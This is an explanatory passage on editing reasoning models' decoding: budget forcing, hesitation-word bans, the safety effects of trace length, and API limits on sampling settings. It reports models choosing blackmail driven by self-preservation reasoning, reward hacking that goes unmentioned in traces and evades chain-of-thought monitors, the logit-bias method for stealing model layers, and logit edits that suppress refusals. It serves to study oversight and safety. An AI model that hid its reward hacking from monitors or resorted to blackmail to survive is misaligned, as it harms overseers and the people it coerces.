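The effect can also reinforce itself. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that inserting a single "wait" into a trace from a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, made another "wait" about 100 times as likely at later positions. For a token that was improbable to begin with, that is like adding 4.6 to its logit, although nobody had edited the later scores.

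### Making a model reason for longer

Budget forcing sets a minimum or maximum length for the reasoning trace. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 hard questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. During decoding, the software shortens a trace by adding the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model then writes its answer. To lengthen a trace, the software masks that marker when the model is about to write it and adds "Wait" instead.

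In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

| Test | Questions | Fine-tuned model | With budget forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (high-school competition) | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 500 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 56.6% | 59.6% |

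The gains are two problems on AIME and six on GPQA, so the evidence for an improvement is modest. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, since the original Qwen model solved only 26.7% of the AIME problems. The benefit of budget forcing levelled off when the software blocked the end of the reasoning six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The self-reinforcing effect of "wait" may contribute to these loops. The software cannot check whether the first answer was wrong, so it makes the model keep reasoning after correct answers too.

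*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a successor to the s1 model that combines budget forcing with majority voting, where the model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. *UniT* (2026) applies budget forcing to a model that improves an image over several rounds. If the model stops early, the software blocks the end-of-text token and adds "Let's edit the image". The model's training examples averaged 3.6 rounds, but it could continue for an average of 4.7.

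### Penalizing a change of approach

A longer trace does not help if the model keeps abandoning approaches that could work. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that two open-weight reasoning models changed approach far more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and that the wrong answers were more than three times as long. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one approach that could have led to the right result, as judged by other language models that were correct about 82% of the time on a test set.

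To keep a model on one approach for longer, the researchers penalized words such as "alternatively":

new logit = original logit − α, during the first β tokens of each approach

They chose α = 3 and β = 600 after testing a range of values on earlier AIME problems. At a temperature of 1, a penalty of 3 divides a token's odds by about 20. A switching word with a probability of 0.90 drops to 0.31, while one with a probability of 0.99 drops only to 0.83. Unlike a ban, the penalty therefore still lets the model change approach early if its scores strongly favour doing so.

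They tested the penalty on AIME 2024, with 32 answers to each problem.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words per answer | Switching words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy did not improve in proportion to the drop in switching words. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than half as many but gained only one point, which could be chance. QwQ gained almost six points with a much smaller reduction. On the other two tests, QwQ's accuracy rose by only 0.6 and 1.5 points. The strongest model gained least, so the penalty may do little for today's much stronger models.

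Prompting the model to persist worked less well. When told to complete every idea, DeepSeek-R1 still used 12.0 switching words per answer, and its accuracy was 72.4%.

*SmartSwitch* (2025) found a smaller benefit from the same penalty, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 31.3%. The paper's own method, which aims to make the model explore promising ideas more deeply, reached 40.0%. Like other fixed biases, the penalty does not vary with what came before a word such as "alternatively", so it discourages every early change of approach, even when the current idea has already failed.

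### Banning hesitation words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, went further and banned such words throughout the trace. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and listed frequent words that signal reconsideration, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe", "check" and "verify". They then searched each model's vocabulary for every token containing one of these words and set its logit to a large negative number. People had to review the matches, because a search for "oh" also finds "Ohio".

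The table shows the results on AIME 2024, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with ban | Average length | Average length with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% | 71.3% | 14,142 tokens | 11,907 tokens |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 70.0% | 69.3% | 15,161 tokens | 11,185 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 12,720 tokens | 10,732 tokens |

The ban shortened the output by 16% to 26%. None of the differences in accuracy is clear, because five runs of 30 problems give 150 answers, so a two-point change is only three answers.

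The ban did more harm to smaller models trained to imitate the traces of stronger ones. Three such Qwen3 models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on the harder AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on the wording of the traces they learned from. The ban also hurt performance on image tasks. On one set of visual reasoning problems, Kimi-VL's output became 60% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

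*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* penalised a similar list of words and shortened answers by about 1,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy, even though its model had also learned by imitation. Problem difficulty may explain the difference, since the Qwen3 models also lost little accuracy on the easiest of their three tests.

The models still checked their work without the banned words. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B rejected a false solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The ban removed the repeated checks and left the useful ones. But the ban applies whether or not a check is useful, so it could remove a necessary one in another problem.

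### Safety with more or less reasoning

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested whether the length of the trace affects how DeepSeek's R1 models respond to harmful requests. They compared three ways of controlling it:

- ZeroThink starts the response with an empty trace, so the model answers immediately.
- LessThink supplies a one-sentence trace, which states that the model can answer without thinking much.
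- MoreThink uses budget forcing to continue the trace until the software has blocked its end ten times or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens.

All three made the models safer than they were by default, and ZeroThink helped most. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong trained tendency towards safety, which harmful reasoning can override. MoreThink may help because a longer trace gives the model more chances to reconsider.

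Another of their comparisons fits this explanation. DeepSeek made R1-70B by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on long reasoning traces. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to harmful requests, it judged the original Llama model's answers safer more often than R1-70B's. Skipping the trace may bring back some of the original model's caution.

The safety metrics may also favour ZeroThink, because they covered the trace and the answer together, and an empty trace can't contain anything harmful. With default settings, 22.4% of the responses to StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. Removing those traces would improve the score even if every answer stayed the same. That improvement matters to a service that shows traces to users, but less to one that hides them.

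Skipping the reasoning also makes a model less capable. Wang, Feng and colleagues found that a prompt-based method for skipping it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.3% to 46.7% for QwQ-32B and from 81.3% to 25.3% for Qwen3-32B. Those runs had a lower token limit, which may account for part of the drop. ZeroThink is therefore unsuitable for difficult tasks. Some APIs also no longer let users turn reasoning off.

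Other evidence suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Jiang and colleagues judged traces and answers separately, and their results give the following rates of unsafe answers:

| Trace | StrongReject | WildJailbreak (jailbreak prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4% | 12% |
| Unsafe | 61% | 82% |

This is only a correlation, because a more persuasive request could make both the trace and the answer unsafe. The RECAP experiments by Peng and colleagues, described earlier, are stronger evidence of causation, because the researchers themselves replaced the trace with unsafe reasoning. Models that had practised correcting such reasoning stayed safe far more often than models with ordinary training.

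Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned two reasoning models on examples of safe reasoning, which made them safer without reducing their performance on six mathematics and coding tests. Teaching a model to reason about safety can therefore avoid the trade-off of removing the trace. However, fine-tuning requires access to the weights, and a decoding edit might trigger this kind of reasoning but can't teach it.

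The simplest way to trigger it is to supply the first words of the trace. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a method that starts every response with "Let's think about safety first". As with the forced openings discussed earlier, the effect depends on whether the text the model generates next is consistent with the supplied words.

### Inserted thoughts and the model's own

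In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much an inserted thought changes a decision. They gave four open-weight reasoning models a fictional scenario in which a model may blackmail someone by threatening to reveal an affair, and also used a second scenario about whistleblowing. At important points in the reasoning trace, they inserted sentences that might discourage the behaviour, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative.

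Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. The researchers compared them with resampled sentences. To get each resampled sentence, they had the model continue the trace many times and kept a continuation that expressed the intended idea. The model could therefore have written that sentence at that point by itself.

The first three sources had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Reasoning about ethics or consequences can change what a model does, but a sentence that doesn't fit the trace may have no effect even if its meaning is right.

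The text close to each insertion gave a misleading picture. Macar and colleagues classified how the surrounding 128 characters on each side changed.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
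| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the nearby plan almost as often as resampled ones but hardly affected the final decision. The model often ignored them or soon returned to its earlier plan. An operator who reads only the few lines after an edit could easily conclude that it worked.

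These results apply more directly to inserted text, such as a safety reminder, than to penalties and bans. A ban removes some options, but the replacement still comes from the model's own alternatives, so it is more likely to fit the trace. That also makes it easier for the model to express the banned idea in other words.

### Whether blocking a word removes the thought

Macar and colleagues also measured how hard it is to remove an idea from a trace. They deleted a sentence and had the model continue from that point. If a later sentence expressed the same idea, they deleted that one too and had the model continue again. An idea's resilience is the number of deletions needed to keep it out.

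This is much stricter than a token ban because it targets meaning. A model can get around a ban on particular words by using synonyms, as happened in the earlier tests of banned phrases. A program judged whether two sentences had the same meaning by comparing numerical summaries of them, so it may still have missed some reworded repetitions.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four deletions. Removing them made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. The KL divergence between the outcomes with and without them was about 0.001 to 0.003.

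Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect on the decision. The most alarming statements in these traces were therefore poor targets for editing. Banning words such as "survival" would make the trace look better but would probably have almost no effect on how often the model blackmails.

A second experiment shows that a hint's influence can persist in a trace that never mentions the hint. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose a trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

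They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first part of the trace, and let it finish 100 times. The more of the trace they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint influenced the answer through many small choices, such as which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

No word list could remove an influence of this kind, because the traces contained no mention of its source. Banning hesitation words could even hide a sign of the influence. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the traces of hinted models, and banning the word everywhere would erase that difference.

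### Clean traces and hidden behaviour

Developers use reasoning traces to look for misconduct that is hard to detect from actions alone. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, during programming tasks to look for reward hacking, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests instead of solving the problem. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

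An edit to the trace can weaken this safeguard. Suppose a programming model is about to write "I could hard-code the expected results", and the operator has banned "hard-code", "hack" and "cheat". The model might instead write "I could return the values that the tests expect", which a keyword search would miss but a language model could still recognize. It might leave out the remark and hard-code the results anyway, or it might solve the problem properly. If the number of alerts falls, the operator can't tell from the traces alone whether the model is cheating less or just mentioning it less.

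This can happen even when the operator only wants to save money. The list of hesitation words includes "but", "check" and "verify", which often introduce the doubts that a monitor needs to see. Wang, Feng and colleagues measured accuracy and length, which would not show whether the shorter traces had become less useful for oversight.

A training result from Google illustrates the danger. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduce the company's approach to safety for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training puts pressure on the written reasoning itself, using a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

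| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the trace did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the total number of hacks rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

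This result comes from training, not decoding. Training changes the weights and can reward a model for hiding what it does, so the habit may remain after training ends. A logit edit doesn't change the weights, so it can't teach concealment, although it can remove the same revealing words directly. The Google result shows that a model's language and behaviour can change in opposite directions, but it can't be used to predict how often a word ban would have that effect.

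A decoding edit also leaves evidence that training does not. The model still computes a score for every banned token, and a server such as vLLM can record the log-probabilities from before the edit. If " hack" had a probability of 30% when the mask removed it, the operator can send that trace for review. But this record covers only the banned words, and the later scores depend on the edited text. To find out what the model would have written and done without the edit, the operator has to run the same tasks without it and check the finished work as well as the traces.

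## Who can edit the scores: hosted models, open weights and responsibility

Only someone who controls the decoding software can log the raw scores or switch an edit off to compare results. People who use the strongest models rarely have that control, because they send requests to a company's servers through an API (an interface for other programs), and the company decides which settings a request can contain. During 2026, Anthropic removed several of these settings.

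### What hosted services allow

OpenAI accepts a logit bias only in Chat Completions, one of its developer interfaces, and only on some models. Its reasoning models generally reject one. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and in 2025 it listed logit bias, temperature, top-p, log-probabilities and the penalties for repeated tokens among the settings that the reasoning models there did not support. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 accepts temperature, top-p and log-probabilities, but only with its reasoning effort set to "none".

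Anthropic narrowed its settings step by step. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, Anthropic told developers to set temperature or top-p but not both. The later steps appear in its migration guides and in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*:

| Release | New limit |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Customers can't prefill the answer |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Customers can't change temperature, top-p or top-k from the default |
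| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Customers can't turn off reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Customers can't force a tool call |
| API version of October 21, 2026 | The API rejects temperature, top-p and top-k on every model |

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, has all of these limits. The October API version is stricter than the rule for Opus 4.7 because it returns an error even if a request sets one of the three fields to its default value, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026). Developers can avoid this by staying on the previous version, dated June 2023, but custom values still work there only on older models. Those models are being retired, including Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027.

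Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a brief reason, that the three settings "no longer apply to current models", and recommends prompting instead. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives no reason for the limits on tool calls and reasoning.

Customers can't edit Claude's reasoning either. The API never returns the raw trace of the Fable models, and it rejects requests that send back altered reasoning blocks. Customers therefore can't use the methods in the previous section, such as inserting "Wait" or banning hesitation words. With Fable 5, Anthropic also added a refusal category for attempts to extract the reasoning. It did give a reason for this one, which is that its terms of service restrict reverse engineering and duplicating the model's outputs. Microsoft warns that trying to extract raw reasoning from OpenAI's models may break its acceptable-use policy and lead to suspension.

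Google's API appears less restrictive. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a software library that connects to several companies' models, shows how to set temperature and top-p for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model is older than Gemini 4, so Google's newest models may not accept the same settings.

Constraining the output's format is one kind of edit that remains widely available on hosted models. Anthropic still offers structured outputs, which guarantee that an answer fits the customer's schema. On Azure, GPT-5 models accept a full grammar, and Microsoft's example also forces the model to call a tool. Customers can therefore still restrict a model to answering " yes" or " no", even if they can no longer make " yes" slightly more likely.

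### How logit bias leaked part of a model

The history of the limits on logit bias is better documented. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer could recover part of a hosted model by combining logit bias with reported log-probabilities.

The logits are the product of the last layer's matrix W and h, the summary of the prefix. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but h contains far fewer numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently. Suppose h is a single number and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose entries in W are 1, 2 and 3. If h is 2, the logits are 2, 4 and 6. If h is 5, they are 5, 10 and 15. Anyone who sees both lists can tell that h contains only one number, because one list is a multiple of the other. They can also tell that the entries of W are in the ratio 1:2:3, though not how large they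 are.

The same reasoning works for a longer h if the customer collects more lists than h has numbers. The customer can then work out the length of h, known as the model's width, and W itself, except for an unknown transformation that corresponds to the unknown scale in the example.

The API reported log-probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, but a customer could push any chosen token into that group by adding a large enough bias. Since the customer knew the size of the bias, they could correct for it and recover the token's original score relative to the others. Repeating this for every token gave the relative scores for the whole vocabulary.

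For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from the unknown transformation, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had not published these widths or the two recovered layers. The attack is not enough to copy a model, since the layers that compute h remain secret.

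OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. One defence is to hide from customers how a bias affects the reported probabilities. vLLM does this by default, because it computes log-probabilities from the raw logits. But Carlini and colleagues also described slower attacks that need no log-probabilities. These attacks find the bias needed to change the model's chosen token, which reveals the gap between two scores. A provider that keeps logit bias can make such attacks expensive by limiting the number or size of the biases, but it can't offer the feature without revealing something about the scores.

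### Running the weights yourself

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it with any decoding software. They can add a bias, mask refusals, subtract a second model's logits or rewrite the reasoning trace, and no API can reject the request. The developer's licence may forbid some uses, but it doesn't technically prevent them.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because the largest ones need several expensive processors. Publishing the weights doesn't by itself give these customers control of decoding.

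| Arrangement | Who controls the scores |
|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's servers | The developer, apart from settings it offers to customers |
| Open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | The hosting company, apart from settings it offers to customers |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | The user |

If the host uses vLLM, for example, a customer can switch on only the custom logits processors that the host has loaded. If those aren't enough, the customer can move to another host or rent a machine and run the same weights there, which isn't possible with a closed model.

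Whoever controls decoding can also remove edits that the developer considers protective. Anthropic adds a watermark to the text of its current models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark may be unreliable on several older models, including Opus 4.6, if a customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic doesn't mention this in its explanation for removing those settings. With open weights, the operator can leave the watermarking code out.

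Safeguards in the decoding software protect an open-weight model only while its operator uses them. Safety training that withstands score edits is part of the weights, though an operator can try to undo it with more training. Knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data is harder to restore.

### Safety tests at one setting

A safety test measures a model together with the settings that the testers used. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request in only two ways, and at a temperature of 1 it refuses with probability 0.97 and complies with probability 0.03. Changing the temperature gives:

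| Temperature | Chance of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 0 |
| 0.2 | About 1 in 35 million |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 15% |

Testers who use greedy decoding would report a perfect score, even though a user at the default temperature would get a harmful opening about once in 33 attempts. Real models can choose among many openings, and a compliant opening doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, but the example shows why results at one setting can be a poor guide to results at another. The chat version of Llama 2 7B rarely gave harmful answers in the ordinary test by Qi and colleagues, but did so more than half the time on other sets of requests when they altered the sampling settings.

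If an API fixes the sampling settings, testers can use just those settings to find out what its customers can do. They still have to sample each prompt many times, because a user who can't raise the temperature can still retry. If each attempt has a 3% chance of producing a compliant opening, 20 independent attempts have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The tests also need to cover any watermark the API adds and the schemas it accepts, since some schemas leave the model no way to refuse.

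If testers try 50 combinations of temperature and top-p on each prompt and count the prompt as failed when any of them produces a harmful answer, the failure rate will rise even if the settings make no difference. With a 2% chance of a harmful answer on each try, 64% of prompts would fail. To isolate the effect of the settings, the testers should also draw 50 answers for each prompt at the default settings.

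People won't always run an open-weight model at its default settings. The developer can't test every edit, but can test the easy ones that worked in earlier experiments, such as higher temperatures, prefilled answers and biases against common refusal tokens. A difference method that cancels the safety training is a more demanding test. It shows what the model can do for someone who also has the base version, which often comes from the same developer.

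Testers also need to confirm that the service applied the settings they requested. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A researcher could therefore set the temperature to zero and publish the result as greedy decoding, even though the model sampled at its default temperature.

A change of API version can also invalidate an old test. Suppose a company tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of 0.2. If the company moves to the October version and deletes the setting to avoid the error, the model will run at 1.0. In the two-opening example, the chance of a compliant opening would rise from one in 35 million to 3%, without any change to the weights. The company should repeat its safety tests before switching.

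### The case for restricting access

Misuse is the most direct reason to restrict edits. When Rachidy and colleagues edited the logits of three open-weight chat models to suppress refusals, the models gave harmful answers to about 90% of harmful requests. A provider that lets customers set any bias on any token would give them some of the same power, though those experiments allowed more elaborate edits than a fixed bias.

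Defenders of access can point out that providers have safeguards besides the model's own refusals. Anthropic runs separate classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its answers as the model writes them. These can stop a harmful answer however the model came to write it. But classifiers make mistakes, and a customer who can edit the scores could steer the wording away from what they recognize. Keeping the model's refusals intact gives the provider a second safeguard. This is a stronger reason to limit large biases than to ban a temperature of 0.2, which makes a refusal more reliable in the example above.

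The second reason is theft. Carlini and colleagues, the best-known proponents of this argument, demonstrated the attack and proposed changes to APIs. Their results justify limits on logit bias and detailed log-probabilities, but a provider could stop short of a complete ban by allowing one or two small biases per request, or by refusing to combine them with log-probabilities. The provider would then still have to estimate how much a determined customer could learn, which would be unnecessary if it removed the feature.

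Adjustable settings can also leave some behaviour untested. A provider that offers five values each for temperature, top-p and top-k has 125 combinations to test before every release, and logit bias adds far more than anyone could test. If the provider keeps the settings fixed, customers use the same system that was tested. The usual reply is that customers can take responsibility for settings they change, as they do for their prompts. This works for a company that runs its own tests, but it gives less protection to that company's users, who don't choose the settings and usually can't see them.

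### The case against

Without log-probabilities, researchers lose measurements that they can't easily replace. A log-probability shows immediately that a model gives some answer a one-in-a-million chance. A researcher who can only sample would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing that answer even once. At 200 tokens per answer, and with Claude Opus 5.5 priced at $20 per million output tokens, this would cost $12,000 for a single prompt. Common outcomes are cheaper to measure. Estimating a probability of 20% to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 samples, or $6.

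Calibration has the same problem. When a calibrated model puts 70% of its probability on an answer, it is right 70% of the time. A business can use these probabilities to decide which answers a person should check. It can estimate them by sampling repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree, but this multiplies the cost of every decision. Asking the model to state its confidence is cheaper, but the number it writes may not match the probability it gives the answer.

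Auditors object to the limits on broader grounds. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who see only a model's outputs can miss faults that access to its weights and internal activations would reveal. By this argument, restoring the temperature setting would help auditors little, because they need much more access than any public API has offered.

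A company can reply that it can give selected auditors deeper access without opening the same controls to everyone. This addresses the concern about misuse, but it lets the company choose who examines its model. Existing programmes don't necessarily cover decoding either. Anthropic lets outside researchers apply for continued access to some retired models, which helps them repeat old experiments. It also gives verified organizations a separate model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but this doesn't restore their control of the scores, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same limits on sampling, prefilling and forced tool calls for both models.

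Some customers want the settings for ordinary reasons. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a post on a programmers' forum, a developer asks how to replace a temperature of zero in applications that need nearly the same output every time. The developer also complains that the change took effect on release day without notice.

Anthropic points out that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. That is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a setting can reduce variation without eliminating it. Prompting is only a partial substitute for setting the temperature. A customer can ask for a fixed wording, and the model may give it a very high probability, but the software still samples at the default temperature.

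The objections are strongest for low temperatures and log-probabilities, which have many legitimate uses and don't by themselves push a model towards harmful text. They are weakest for unlimited logit bias, where experiments support concerns about both misuse and theft. A provider could treat the two differently, for example by allowing temperatures between 0 and 1 and reporting a few rounded log-probabilities. Rounding would make theft harder while leaving the numbers useful for most decisions about which answers to check.

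### Who is responsible for an edit

On a hosted closed model, the developer controls almost everything that happens to the scores, so it is in the best position to test the result. The customer still chooses the prompt, the schema and what to do with the answer. If a shop's schema forces the model to choose "refund" or "exchange" and the shop pays out on a wrong answer, the developer could not have caught the mistake by testing the model alone.

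Anthropic's rules divide some duties in this way. Anthropic adds watermarks under a European code of practice, but it tells businesses that build on Claude to assess their own obligations under the EU's AI Act. In October 2026 it also began letting platforms and resellers identify the customer behind each request. If a customer breaks the rules, Anthropic can then act against that customer instead of the whole platform.

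With open weights, the operator runs the model directly, without a company in between. The developer is responsible for what it trained and released, and for failing to test foreseeable edits. But an operator who adds a logits processor creates a system the developer never evaluated, and may be the only person who knows about the edit. The developer's published refusal rates don't apply to that system until the operator measures them again.

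Users can't tell whether an answer came from edited scores, because it looks like any other text. An operator can help by publishing the model's name, its sampling settings, any biases or masks, and the date of the last safety test. Outside testers would then know which system they were testing and could try to reproduce the results.
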